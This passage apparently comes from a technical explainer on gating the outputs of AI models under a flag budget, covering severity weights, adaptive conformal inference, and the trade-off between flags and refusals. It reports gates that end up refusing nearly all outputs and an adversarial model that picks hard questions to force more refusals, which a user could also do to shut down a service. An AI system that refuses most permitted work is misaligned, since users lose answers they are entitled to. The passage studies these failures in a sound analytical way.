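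Severity weights make serious harms count for more towards the limit. An operator could give an insult a weight of 1 and help with a violent crime a weight of 100, and limit the total weight to θn + c. If the unused allowance can't exceed 10, a gate that checks each output's flag before releasing it will never release an output with a weight of 100. The proof for adaptive conformal inference also works with weights if the operator scales them to lie between 0 and 1, since it only requires the loss to be zero when the gate refuses. But someone has to decide how many insults are as bad as one serious harm, and a classifier has to recognise the serious harm.

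### Refusing nearly everything

A gate that refuses every output has a flag rate of zero. In Opoku and Banahene's tests on multiple-choice exam questions, a small model often gave the correct answer a very low probability. All the updating methods met their error target, but every method's threshold was so high that the system would have withheld the answer or asked for a review on at least 99.9% of questions.

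A gate can also reach this point without the operator intending it, if hostile users share a budget with everyone else. When Lee, Jung and Park let a second model choose questions to cause errors, it began by asking only hard ones, and the system refused much more often. A user who wanted to shut down a service could do the same with prompts that lead to flags. Separate budgets for each account would limit the damage, unless the user can open many accounts.

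The usual reply is to measure refusals alongside flags. Shields minimise a penalty on their interventions, and Khosravi and Huo prove that, if conditions are stable, the total number of outputs their method withholds unnecessarily stays bounded however long it runs. But no operator can promise both few flags and few refusals whatever the traffic. If 5% of the model's outputs would be flagged and the ceiling for released outputs is 1 in 1,000, the gate must refuse at least 4.9% of outputs, by Kotte's formula.
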